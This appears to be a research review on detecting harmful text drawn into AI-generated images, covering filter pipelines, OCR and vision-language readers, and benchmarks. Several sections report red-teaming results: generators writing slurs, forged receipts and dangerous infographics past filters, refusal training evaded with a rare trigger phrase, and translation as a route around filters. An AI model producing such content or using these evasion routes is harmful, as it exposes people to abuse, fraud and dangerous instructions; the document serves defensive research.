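# Detecting and moderating text rendered in AI-generated images

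## Rendered text and the checks around an image generator

An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The leading generators can now also draw legible writing, including on shop signs, menus, slides and whole newspaper pages. Rendered text is the words that a generator draws as part of a picture. Companies that run generators use automatic checks to block requests and pictures that break company rules. Much of the research behind these checks dealt with depicted scenes, especially violence and nudity. Moderating rendered text means extending the checks to the meaning of the words in a picture.

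Inscriptive harm lies in what the rendered text says, whatever the picture shows. For example, two photographs of an office whiteboard might be identical except that one reads "Budget meeting at 10, Room 4" and the other reads "Budget meeting cancelled". If the meeting is going ahead, the second photograph will mislead anyone who believes it, which is a very mild inscriptive harm. Depictive harm lies in what the picture shows, such as gore, and would remain if all the text were removed. Joint harm occurs when a text and a picture are each harmless alone but harmful in combination.

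Two neighbouring fields also use the word "typographic", so searches for it mix them with this one. A typographic attack is text placed in an image to mislead the model that looks at it. For example, someone tapes a note reading "teapot" to a toaster, and an image classifier labels the toaster a teapot. Rendered text is a model's output, but the two problems overlap when an automatic filter inspects a generated image, because the text is then the filter's input. The other field is typography in the everyday sense, the design of letters. In *FontUse*, Xin, Endo and Kanamori (2026) annotated about 70,000 font-design images and trained three existing generators on part of them, so that a request for chalk-like café lettering produces chalk-like letters. Their work does not consider whether the words are harmful.

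### From garbled letters to full pages

Xin and colleagues note that early systems such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion often produced illegible text. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the process throughout.

Several features of this design make accurate spelling difficult. Many text encoders cut the prompt into chunks larger than single letters and so lose information about individual characters. A diffusion model also tolerates small errors, which matter little when a tree has a branch out of place but make a price wrong when they change a digit. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test suite for dense text in generated images, uses this contrast to explain why writing is hard. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, and compression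 can damage fine strokes. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) presents a generator that works directly on pixels, and its developers attribute part of its accuracy with text to that choice.

Better text encoders made rendered text much more legible. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, attribute the legible lettering of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and DeepFloyd IF to encoders such as CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and T5, a large language model. Developers also changed the training pictures. Those behind *Nucleus-Image* (2026) printed text onto clean backgrounds in many fonts, sizes, colours and languages, used the exact wording as the caption, and moved from single words to paragraphs as training went on. The Qwen Team, in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), describes special captions for slides, comics and posters that record the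 dense text and its layout. Their model encodes prompts with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, instead of an ordinary text encoder. It accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to specify a full slide.

Other image generators are built into a general-purpose model. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) announced image generation within its main chat model and listed "reliably incorporating text into images" among its abilities. The addendum contrasts the new system with DALL·E and describes it as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes a sentence. Google's image models come from a similar line of models, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026)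 describes a family of "natively multimodal" models.

How well image generators render text depends heavily on the model and the amount of text. *UltraText Bench* contains 432 prompts, half English and half Chinese, for 24 kinds of scene, from road signs to invoices. Each prompt lists every string the image should contain. A VLM rates the image against that list from 0 to 100, mostly on whether the text is correct, complete and readable. English prompts average 490 characters at the lightest level and 2,387 at the heaviest, while Chinese prompts average 744 at the heaviest.

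| Model | Overall | English, lightest | English, heaviest | Chinese, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.48 | 18.48 | 9.14 | 0.94 |
| GPT Image 1 (high quality) | 37.91 | 75.81 | 37.92 | 9.06 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 67.96 | 86.50 | 42.86 | 49.90 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 77.89 | 84.16 | 57.67 | 83.23 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 98.82 | 96.82 | 97.12 |
| GPT Image 2 (low quality) | 99.35 | 99.73 | 99.36 | 98.61 |

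These scores are a model's ratings, not percentages of correct characters. Ten human participants checked the automatic scores, but the paper gives no figure for how well they agreed with the VLM, and it shows one image that received full marks despite degraded small characters. The gaps between rows are too wide for scoring errors like this to explain.

On LongText-Bench, whose English prompts run to only 30 to 50 words, *HiDream-O1-Image* reports English scores of 0.956 out of 1 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 0.960 for GPT Image 2. In Chinese, the same models score 0.619 and 0.961. OpenAI's older model could therefore already render short English texts, and the newer one improved on longer texts and Chinese. Length remains a problem for other models. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports errors that grow steadily worse as the text gets longer, and the Qwen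 Team describes the same pattern, with distorted letters, missing characters and collapsing layouts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, still calls text the weakest dimension for nearly all models, based on an evaluation from 2025. That verdict is out of date for the two best commercial models in the table, but large amounts of English text remain hard for Boogu-Image and Qwen-Image, whose weights anyone can download.

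Developers now advertise legible text as a feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists "dense text" among the model's advances, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* claims more accurate infographics. Google says that Nano Banana 2 can translate the text inside an image, according to eWeek's *Google Debuts Nano Banana 2 for Faster, Cleaner AI Image Generation*, so a user could translate a harmful poster into a language that a filter handles badly. There are already newer models than those in the table. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Nano Banana 2.1, and on 4 November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* announced a further version and reported that the company's output was 4 billion images a week.

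### Four kinds of inscriptive harm

Abusive words are the easiest kind of rendered text for researchers to test for. Kumar and colleagues prompted five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and the autoregressive model Infinity, and found that all five would write insults, slurs and sexually explicit terms into pictures. The harm often comes from a single word, so a check mostly needs to recognise that word.

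To give dangerous instructions in text, an image generator has to render more than a single word. OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In limited cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to give a novice some real help, and OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests that it normally gives to language models. The generator had to draw its working and final answer in a picture, and OpenAI graded only the final answer. This method makes sense only for a generator that can write out an answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

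Forged or fraudulent documents pose a different difficulty because the words on them are usually harmless. A receipt for two coffees that nobody bought is fraudulent, but it contains nothing that a list of banned words would catch. *UltraText Bench* includes receipts, invoices, letters and certificates among its scenes, and GPT Image 2 scores close to the maximum across the set. This shows that the model can produce convincing paperwork, but not how often people use it to deceive anyone.

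The remaining kind is threats against real people and false claims about them, such as an invented headline on an otherwise believable front page. A threat is often recognisable from its wording, but a false claim may be polite and correctly spelled, so judging it takes knowledge of the facts. OpenAI sorts the prompts in its tests of Images 2.5 into nine policy areas. The closest match is a mixed "other" group that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", a phrase that fits faked photographs better than false written claims.

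### From prompt to user

In a typical system a request passes through these parts in order:

prompt → prompt filter → text encoder → generator → image filter → user

Suppose the prompt asks for an office whiteboard with the words "Budget meeting cancelled". The prompt filter, which checks the request before any image exists, receives those words as plain text, exactly as written. The text encoder receives the same text and converts it into a long list of numbers, which an ordinary word filter cannot read. The generator uses these numbers to produce a grid of coloured pixels. The words are now part of the picture, with no transcript attached. (In a natively multimodal system, one model both takes in the request and makes the picture.) The image filter, which checks the finished picture, has to recover the words from the pixels before it can assess their meaning, whereas the user can read them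 directly.

A prompt filter sees the words in their cleanest form, but it isn't enough on its own because the words in the picture can differ from those in the prompt. Generators misspell and omit words, and *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* shows cases in which a model added unrequested sentences after the requested text. Some products add words by design. ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, has a "thinking" mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a researched picture. A user can request an infographic on the water cycle without supplying any of its text, which leaves the prompt filter with little more than a topic to judge.

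OpenAI's deployed system follows the general order but adds a check in the middle. For Images 2.0, classifiers screen the request and block it if it breaks policy. A second model then checks all text and images entering the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user receives it. In Images 2.5, a large language model does the first screening. The model that does the later checks is a guard model, which is a model trained to label prompts, texts or images as allowed or disallowed under a policy. OpenAI calls it a "safety reasoning model" and says that it takes both images and text. Neither system card mentions a separate step for transcribing the words in a picture.

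The older way to check rendered text is to extract it first. Optical character recognition (OCR) locates text in an image and turns it into a character string. Layout analysis groups the located pieces into blocks, finds their reading order and identifies the surface or document they belong to. A semantic check then judges whether the meaning of the extracted text breaks a stated policy. Kumar and colleagues built a short version of this process that passes OCR output to Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language. A vision-language model (VLM) can do the whole task at once, since an operator can show it an image and ask whether the writing breaks a given rule.

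Recall and the false positive rate describe how well any of these checks performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 whiteboard pictures break a rule, a check that flags 45 of them and 19 of the 950 harmless ones has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Neither figure means much alone, since a useless check that flags everything has perfect recall. A figure's meaning also depends on which part of the system it covers. OpenAI, for example, reports recall for the prompt layer, the image layer, and the two combined, where an image counts as caught if either layer detects it.

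In *UltraText Bench*, safety checks rejected five of 1,728 planned images from GPT Image 2, although the prompts describe menus, invoices and similar everyday material. If every prompt was harmless, that is a false positive rate of about 0.3%. All five rejections came from two prompts. One was rejected on all four attempts and the other on only one of four, so the same request can pass on one attempt and fail on another.

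## Why filters built for pictures miss words

A company that runs an image generator has several chances to stop harmful rendered text. The model may refuse the request, the prompt filter may block it, or the image filter may hold back the finished picture. The blind-spot argument holds that each of these safeguards is weak where words are concerned:

1. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in conversations where the answer is text, and those refusals need not carry over when the answer is a picture.
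2. Image filters learn to recognise harmful scenes, which teaches them little about sentences.
3. The harmful words need not be in the prompt, because the generator can compose them.

If all of this is true, harmful text can reach a user even when every safeguard works as designed. The premises show only that such failures are possible, not how often they happen. The evidence on frequency is patchy, and some of it counts against the argument.

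### Refusing to write and refusing to draw

Refusal training pairs many harmful requests with written refusals. A model might learn from this to avoid a subject altogether, and so also decline to draw a poster about it. Or it might learn only which wordings call for a written refusal.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Janus-Pro, a small open model that produces both text and images from one language-model core, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The researchers first taught the model to draw feet when a prompt mentioned "secondary balance units", a phrase rarely used online. They then trained it, in text only, to refuse requests that named feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept ordinary requests. The model then refused 89% of requests that named feet but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. When the researchers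 skipped the written reply and started image generation directly, the model could still draw feet.

The experiment was small, and refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs. It also involved feet, which are a depicted subject rather than writing. Because the odd phrase changes the wording of the request, the result is at least as much evidence that refusals depend on familiar words as it is of a split between text and pictures.

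Aerni and colleagues found a clearer split between what a model can draw and what it can describe. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in writing. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with about 45% for the descriptions. If a model can use knowledge when it draws but not when it writes, a refusal in one mode could plausibly fail to transfer to the other. This is only an analogy, since the poster test did not measure refusals.

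*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of how often models produce harmful output in response to harmful requests. It tests 15 models on 6,802 scenarios covering seven combinations of text and image input and output. Three AI judges decided whether each response was harmful, and their severity ratings correlated closely with those of human annotators (0.96). GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of text-to-image requests and 6.2% of text-to-text requests. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 44.0% and 36.4%.

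These pairs of numbers are less comparable than they look. The image scenarios came from 781 target descriptions and the text scenarios from a different 1,226, sorted into different categories of harm, so the requests GPT-5 refused to write were not the same ones it agreed to draw. The Gemini figures also combine two models: Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the pictures. Most of the open models did worse on direct image requests than on text requests, but Nexus-GEN did about the same on both (42.6% and 43.1%). OmniGen2 produced harmful output in 26.1% of tasks that combined several images, well below its 44.3% for text answers. A weak model may look safe on such tasks because it cannot assemble the picture.

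Lee and colleagues distinguished refusals written by the model itself from requests blocked by the surrounding system. Most of GPT-5's refusals of text requests came from the model. For image requests, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 showed only system blocks, which Lee and colleagues think may come from extra filters around image generation. This suggests that these two products relied mostly on filters, rather than trained refusals, to stop image requests.

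Only one of these comparisons directly concerns rendered text. In a pilot for *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave one Gemini image preview model 400 harmful requests, each once as a text request and once as an image request. The model fulfilled the image requests more often, by an average of 43.8%. This agrees in direction with the GPT-5 result, but the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, since the pilot tested only one model with one attempt per form. The labels recorded only refusal or compliance, so a picture that just repeated the request's wording would count the same as one that added usable detail. The text and image versions may therefore not have asked for the same thing.

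Harmful content can be more useful as a picture than as text. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers requests for documents, diagrams and interfaces that are harmful because of what they help someone do. Five raters compared 100 generated pictures with text versions of the same content and judged the pictures more useful for the harmful purpose in all five categories. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and imitation interfaces, which depend heavily on looking official.

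### Scenes and sentences

Developers usually build an image filter by collecting pictures, labeling them harmful or harmless, and training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the harmful pictures mostly show nudity and violence, the classifier learns to respond to things like bare skin and blood. Training does little to teach it what a row of letters means, because that would rarely help with the task. The two office whiteboards with conflicting notices about a budget meeting differ only in a few dark strokes, so a scene classifier can treat them as the same picture.

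Kumar and colleagues built ToxicBench, a benchmark for testing this. It uses 218 prompt templates that ask for a word in a picture, such as on a sign held by a little panda or on a photographer's T-shirt. They took 2,954 English slurs from two public lists and kept the 437 that Detoxify, the abusive-language classifier, scored above 0.9 out of 1. They used 337 of these words for training and kept the other 100 for testing, so that a safety method could not succeed by memorising the test words. Combining every template with every word gives 73,466 training prompts and 21,800 test prompts.

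The selection rule ensures that Detoxify recognises every word in the benchmark when given it as plain text, so a check that fails on the pictures is not failing because the words are obscure. Kumar and colleagues ran two picture-trained detectors on the output of five generators: the Multiheaded Detector, from earlier research on unsafe generated images, and the filter that accompanies Stable Diffusion.

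| Generator | Flagged by Multiheaded Detector | Flagged by Stable Diffusion filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 13.95% | 33.18% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40% | 34.32% |
| FLUX | 16.24% | 46.45% |
| SDXL | 6.63% | 27.45% |
| Infinity | 9.67% | 31.23% |

Both detectors missed more than half of the pictures from every generator, but the Stable Diffusion filter did at least twice as well as the other. Kumar and colleagues attribute its results to CLIP, the model it is built on. Nobody trained the filter to look for text, but CLIP's training captions often repeat a word visible in the picture, as when a photograph of a bakery sign has the caption "bakery". CLIP learns to read a little from such captions, and the filter inherits some of that ability.

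The explanation is plausible, but the results in the table are not enough to confirm it or rule it out. The filter did best on images from FLUX, the generator with the strongest text rendering, which is consistent with the filter partly reading the words. The Multiheaded Detector also did best on FLUX, so clearer lettering helped both detectors.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct results, because SDXL often garbles text and a detector is right to pass an unreadable sign. Garbling explains few of the misses for FLUX, since a check that began by transcribing the text recognised offensive wording in most of its pictures. The table covers only pictures requested with offensive words, so it gives no false positive rate. The benchmark also tests only a word or a short phrase at a time, which makes it a poor guide to how these detectors would handle a paragraph of false medical advice.

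A more basic reason not to read the table as proof of a blind spot for words is that moderation tools also miss plenty of harmful scenes. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people label 1,500 pictures that five open models had made from harmful prompts, and used those labels to assess automated moderation tools. Most of what the tools flagged was harmful (high precision), but they missed a large share of the harmful pictures (low recall). The prompts asked for gore, sexual content, self-harm, stereotypes and hate speech, and the tools were especially poor at flagging the last two.

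A low detection rate therefore does not by itself show that text is the difficulty. The ideal test would run one filter on depictive and inscriptive harms of similar severity, and neither study does so. ToxicBench does, however, compare methods on the same pictures. Transcribing the words and judging them as text caught far more than either picture-trained detector, which is hard to explain unless the detectors missed much of the words' meaning.

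Newer guard models do not clearly avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 generated pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types. Recall from the picture alone ranged from 1.6% for LlavaGuard to 44.0% for Shieldstral. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful pictures from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt, so the prompt contained evidence that the detector had missed in the picture.

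Zhu and colleagues also tested general-purpose VLMs. With a single general safety policy, the open model Qwen3-VL caught 49.8% of the harmful pictures and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 62.6%. The researchers then asked more specific questions: whether the relevant content was present, whether it would do substantial harm, whether the visual form helped it do so, and whether anything in the picture made it harmless. Recall rose to 80.4% for Qwen3-VL and 90.8% for GPT-5.4. Both models could presumably read the pictures before the change, so the instructions about what to look for caused much of the earlier failure.

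Those last figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Zhu and colleagues based the questions on the same five categories they used to build the benchmark. Neither VLM flagged any harmless picture, but with only 200 such pictures the true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. The harm in FVH-Bench comes from text, graphics and layout together, so the results do not show the effect of rendered text alone. Text does seem to matter a great deal, however. Of five aspects of picture quality, the quality of text and data correlated most strongly with how fully a picture realised the intended harm (0.44, after controlling for the prompt and the generator).

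### Words that do not exist yet

A prompt filter can estimate how risky a topic is, but it cannot check wording that the generator has yet to write. If someone asks for a poster with a local bakery's Saturday opening hours and does not give the hours, the generator might fill in "Open 9 to 5" when the bakery closes at noon. The request contained no false statement, and on another attempt the generator might have written the correct hours. The filter could prevent the error only by blocking every request that leaves some wording to the generator, and nearly all of those are harmless.

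Kumar and colleagues found that unrequested text is common even when the prompt specifies the wording. When they asked for the word "Newspaper", most models drew a sample newspaper with extra text on it. Every model they tested produced overlong text, often enough to make the standard Levenshtein distance unreliable. This distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. If the requested word is "Newspaper" and the picture reads "Newspaper Daily Edition", the distance is 14, even though the requested word is correct. Their replacement measure compares the request with short runs of neighbouring words in the picture and keeps the best match, which here gives a distance of zero.

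Filler text on a mock newspaper is very different from harmful text that nobody asked for. There is better evidence of harmless requests leading to harmful results in depicted scenes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that earlier research found generators adding harmful elements to pictures whose prompts seemed safe. *UniSAFE* also includes tasks in which every instruction and input image looks harmless and the harm appears only in the result. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 34.8% of tasks that combined several images and 31.3% of those that edited a picture over several turns, compared with 26.4% for direct requests. Gemini 2.5 produced harmful pictures more often when editing over several turns (53.9%) than on direct requests, but not when combining images (43.5%). A filter that examines one request at a time is poorly suited to catching such cases, whether the harm is in the scene or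 the lettering.

The premise about composed words has the simplest logic, but it has been measured the least directly. In ToxicBench, every offensive word is already in the prompt. In FVH-Bench, human reviewers accepted a request only if its harmful objective was clear. Neither benchmark can therefore measure how often a generator writes something harmful that the request did not reveal.

### Do deployed systems already cope?

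These weaknesses may matter little in practice, because commercial products surround the generator with several layers of checks. Xie and colleagues tested four commercial models with two sets of unmodified harmful requests. Success rates ranged from 0 to 29% across the models on one set and from 0 to 34% on the other, with GPT Image 2 at 0% on both. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from such a test which layer stopped the requests, though it was possibly the monitor that inspects finished pictures.

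GPT-5, acting as a VLM judge, rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable its harmful content was, and the researchers counted a score of 4 or more as a success. They report over 95% agreement with a manual review. Under this threshold, a picture with vague or incomplete harmful text counts as a failure, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean a high refusal rate.

The scoring may also explain why these figures are so much lower than those in the pilot comparison. The pilot's gap of 43.8 points implies that the Gemini preview model fulfilled at least 43.8% of the image requests on average, more than the success rate of any of the four commercial models. The pilot used a different model. It also counted any compliance, however slight, so many of the pictures behind the gap may have contained little that anyone could use.

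Zhu and colleagues sent 669 harmful requests to 11 current generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. GPT Image 2 let none of the blunt requests succeed, but it refused only 5.38% of these, which was still the highest rate among the 11.

The difference probably comes from the requests. Xie and colleagues' unmodified requests state a harmful aim outright. The requests in FVH-Bench ask for a particular document, diagram or interface, and the harm lies in how the result would be used. A filter that responds to alarming language therefore has less to detect, as with the fake receipt for two coffees. GPT-5.4 wrote the FVH-Bench requests, including their framing, so they are not a sample of what real users ask for, and the 2.45% doesn't measure how often harmful pictures get through in ordinary use.

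GPT Image 2's pictures averaged 4.93 out of 5 for how fully they realised the intended harm and 4.20 for how usable they were. The three AI judges who gave these scores knew which harm each picture was supposed to contain, which may have made them generous, but their ratings closely tracked those of human raters on a sample of 300 pictures. Fabricated evidence was the least usable category, averaging 3.57 across the generators, so convincing forgeries still seem harder to produce than persuasive posters.

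Across the 11 models, generators that followed the requests more faithfully also produced more harmful pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is partly because every request asked for something harmful, so a faithful picture would contain it. Refusals still matter more for capable generators, because a weaker generator's garbled text may spoil the harmful document even if no filter blocks it.

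## Recognising the characters

Transcribing the words before judging them caught far more of the offensive images in ToxicBench than either scene detector did. However, a semantic check cannot flag a word that OCR has dropped or garbled, so the approach depends on an accurate transcript. Accuracy varies with the lettering, the script and the type of recognition system.

### From pixels to a string

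A dedicated OCR engine such as EasyOCR or Tesseract first uses a detector to estimate how likely each part of an image is to contain text, and draws a box around each likely region. It then rotates or warps each region into a level strip, so that letters on a tilted café sign, for example, resemble letters on a page.

A recogniser turns each strip into characters. *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (Ye, Du et al., 2026) describes three common designs. One predicts all the characters at once, and another predicts them one by one, using the earlier characters to help predict the next. The third, connectionist temporal classification, treats the strip as a row of narrow slices and predicts a character or a blank for each. It then merges repeated neighbours and, after that, removes the blanks. Slices labelled b, b, o, blank, o, k become "book", but without the blank the two o's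 would merge and give "bok".

The recogniser also gives each character a probability, which the engine combines into a confidence score for the word. If the four letters of "open" score 0.99, 0.98, 0.55 and 0.97, their product is about 0.52, and the recogniser was least sure of the "e". Engines often discard words below a set confidence. This keeps random texture from being read as text in a scanned archive, but in a safety check it can remove the word the check needed to catch, without any warning. An operator could instead send low-confidence regions to a second reader.

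*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) points out that mistakes carry forward from one stage to the next. If the detector misses the sign on the café door, the recogniser never receives it, and nothing in the final transcript shows that it is missing.

### Measuring errors in a transcript

A program can calculate edit distance, another name for Levenshtein distance, by building up from shorter pieces. Each insertion, deletion or substitution of a character counts as one edit. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then:

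D(i, j) = min[ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they differ. The starting values are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a string into nothing takes one deletion per character. The character error rate is the distance between a transcript and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation applied to whole words.

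Suppose a generator is meant to write "open late" and the OCR output is "welcome opon late daily". The target has 9 characters and the output has 23, so converting one to the other takes at least 14 insertions. The wrong letter in "opon" adds a substitution, which makes the edit distance 15. Fourteen of those edits come from two extra words and their spaces, which don't hide the message.

Kumar and colleagues' replacement measure, the n-gram distance, avoids this problem. It compares a target of n words with every run of 1 to n + 1 neighbouring words in the OCR output. In the example, these runs are four single words, three pairs and two triples, and the best match is "opon late", at a distance of 1. Including runs one word longer than the target helps when OCR splits a word, since "open la te" is also only one edit from "open late".

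Kumar and colleagues score generators with both distances, which measure different things. The n-gram distance shows whether the requested words appear somewhere in the picture, but doesn't count anything outside the best match.

### When the reader predicts the words

A vision-language model (VLM) reads text without separate detection and recognition stages. It converts the image into numbers and writes out the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image and the text written so far. This context can help it recover a blurred letter, but it can also make it write a likely word in place of the one in the image.

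In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs copy altered text faithfully, using 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters by scrambling letters within words or substituting random or lookalike characters, then printed the text clearly. The correct transcription of "prbolem" is "prbolem", but a VLM will often return "problem". On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional engines, 3.42 points for VLMs trained specifically for OCR and 6.90 points for general-purpose VLMs. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with an increase of at most 0.23 points, so VLMs do not inevitably rewrite what they read.

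When asked to read one highlighted word, Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original spelling for only 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters. It copied 69.2% of the scrambled words and 62.8% of the lookalike words exactly, and most of the rest were near misses. It corrected 7.6% to 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Each length group contained fewer than 90 words, so the exact length at which correction stops is uncertain.

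The altered words also caused errors in reading the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages that contained scrambled ones. In the highlighted-word test, it sometimes returned a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" instead of "Leonardo". A check that searches for particular words could therefore raise a false alarm because the VLM copied text from the wrong place.

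A stronger grasp of language can make a model worse at reading non-words and jumbled strings. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a method for restoring language ability that a model loses when it learns to process images. The resulting model read "PEAEC" as "peace" and failed on 11 of 50 such strings, compared with 4 of 50 for a model with weaker language expectations.

Expectation may not explain every error. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five VLMs with two traditional engines on Ancient Greek and Arabic print. When characters were heavily altered, the median character error rate rose by 10.55 to 42.45 points for the VLMs and by 2.53 to 6.05 points for the traditional engines. The researchers say that the VLMs might have been repairing the text or might have struggled with unfamiliar sequences. They compared the probability of each piece of Greek output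 with and without the image. The image contributed less when olmOCR-2-7B substituted a real but wrong word than when it made an ordinary misreading of letters, as one would expect from guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the word substitutions.

Telling a model not to correct text makes it do so less, but doesn't stop it entirely. Lee, Ak and colleagues found that this instruction reduced the damage from altered text by roughly 30% to 50% in two Qwen models, but the models' error rates on clean text rose slightly. Gardella and colleagues gave similar instructions when testing OCR on 175 typewritten pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas", though it left "permamentes" unchanged. Some VLMs also skipped large parts of a page or fell into repetitive loops.

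Average scores can hide failures of this kind. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.72%, far better than EasyOCR's 20.70%. But it failed badly on a few pages, which raised its mean to 11.17%, slightly worse than the 10.23% of DocTR, a traditional engine. For a moderator, one skipped paragraph may matter more than hundreds of small misspellings.

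A historian wants misspellings preserved, but correcting them can help a moderator, who wants to know what a viewer will understand. If a generator misspells an insult and the VLM corrects it, the semantic check has a better chance of catching it. The VLM could also turn a garbled harmless word into an insult, or an insult into something harmless. Qwen3-VL-4B corrected only about one altered word in twenty, so an operator cannot count on correction to either help or harm moderation.

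A reader can also return a marker instead of a transcription. *TextPecker* (2026) describes a reader for generated images that marks malformed letters and words it cannot recognise. Xin and colleagues likewise prompted their VLM to return one symbol when it found no text and another for non-Roman writing. A safety check could flag images with these markers for closer review.

### Decorative, handwritten and small lettering

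Decorative lettering is hard for traditional engines, and generators produce it on request. *Confidence-Aware Ensemble and Long-Word Refinement for Artistic Text Recognition* (2026) describes artistic text in which objects replace letters, or in which distortion brings a word close to the limit of human readability. Xin and colleagues tested five readers on 100 decorative font images:

| Reader | Character error rate |
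|---|---|
| Tesseract | 71.88% |
| EasyOCR | 36.23% |
| PaddleOCR v3 | 12.44% |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini on cropped words | 2.18% |

The last entry is the paper's own method, which uses a detector to locate each word before the VLM reads it. A VLM can therefore handle recognition while a conventional detector still records each word's position. The sample is small and in English, but the gap between EasyOCR and the two VLM readers is very large.

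Specialist recognisers sometimes outperform VLMs. On 1,511 images of artistic text, Ye and colleagues report that their specialist recogniser read 90.40% of words correctly, compared with 81.54% for the best OCR-trained VLM and 78.36% for the best general-purpose VLM. Their recogniser preserves the original proportions of each strip, because resizing every strip to a fixed shape, as many recognisers do, distorts tall or curved words. Its training data included a million varied and realistic pictures of artistic text from an image generator, although the researchers warn that the generator's lettering was less predictable than text produced by ordinary software.

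The two tests also use different measures. A word counts as wrong if any of its characters is wrong, so a character error rate of 2.18% would make about 12% of six-letter words wrong if the errors were independent.

Handwriting is also hard for VLMs. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models the same tasks as plain text and as images of text, and handwriting consistently lowered performance more than the other renderings did. The *LinguDistill* model failed on 20 of 50 handwriting items, including one where it read "soul" as "saul". The comparison model also failed on 11 of those 20, so ambiguous strokes mattered at least as much as language expectations.

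Small print is less of a problem when it is clean. Lee, Ak and colleagues used pages in 9-point type that averaged about 600 words in English. Before any alteration, Tesseract's word error rate on them was 0.31%, and the best VLM's was 0.14%. A label in the background of a generated photograph is harder to read, because each letter may cover only a few pixels and the generator may have drawn it badly.

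### Scripts that readers barely know

Script can affect recognition far more than font. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 158 scripts, using clean images and versions that imitate aged paper. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best system overall, transcribed 95.3% of Latin-script samples with a character error rate of at most 5%. By the same measure, it averaged 82.7% across nine other fairly common scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, but 7.7% across the remaining 148, where no other system did better.

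Many of those 148 scripts are historical, but they also include Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. The systems often failed without any warning. A model might return fluent-looking Devanagari for Gujarati text, or Arabic for Thaana, the script of the Maldives. A semantic check would then evaluate words that never appeared in the picture.

Moderators need to handle only the scripts that generators can draw. *UltraText Bench* and LongText-Bench measured English and Chinese, so they don't show how well generators write Khmer or Sinhala. If generators can write these scripts before OCR systems can read them, a transcript-based filter will have little usable text to check.

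The accuracy of traditional engines also varies widely between languages. Tesseract's word error rate on unaltered pages was 0.31% in English but 40.10% in Korean, where the best VLM's was 4.03%. Specialised training can make a traditional engine more accurate than a VLM. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that Kraken, a traditional engine trained on similar Arabic books, had a median character error rate of 3.1%, while the best VLM had 10.5%.

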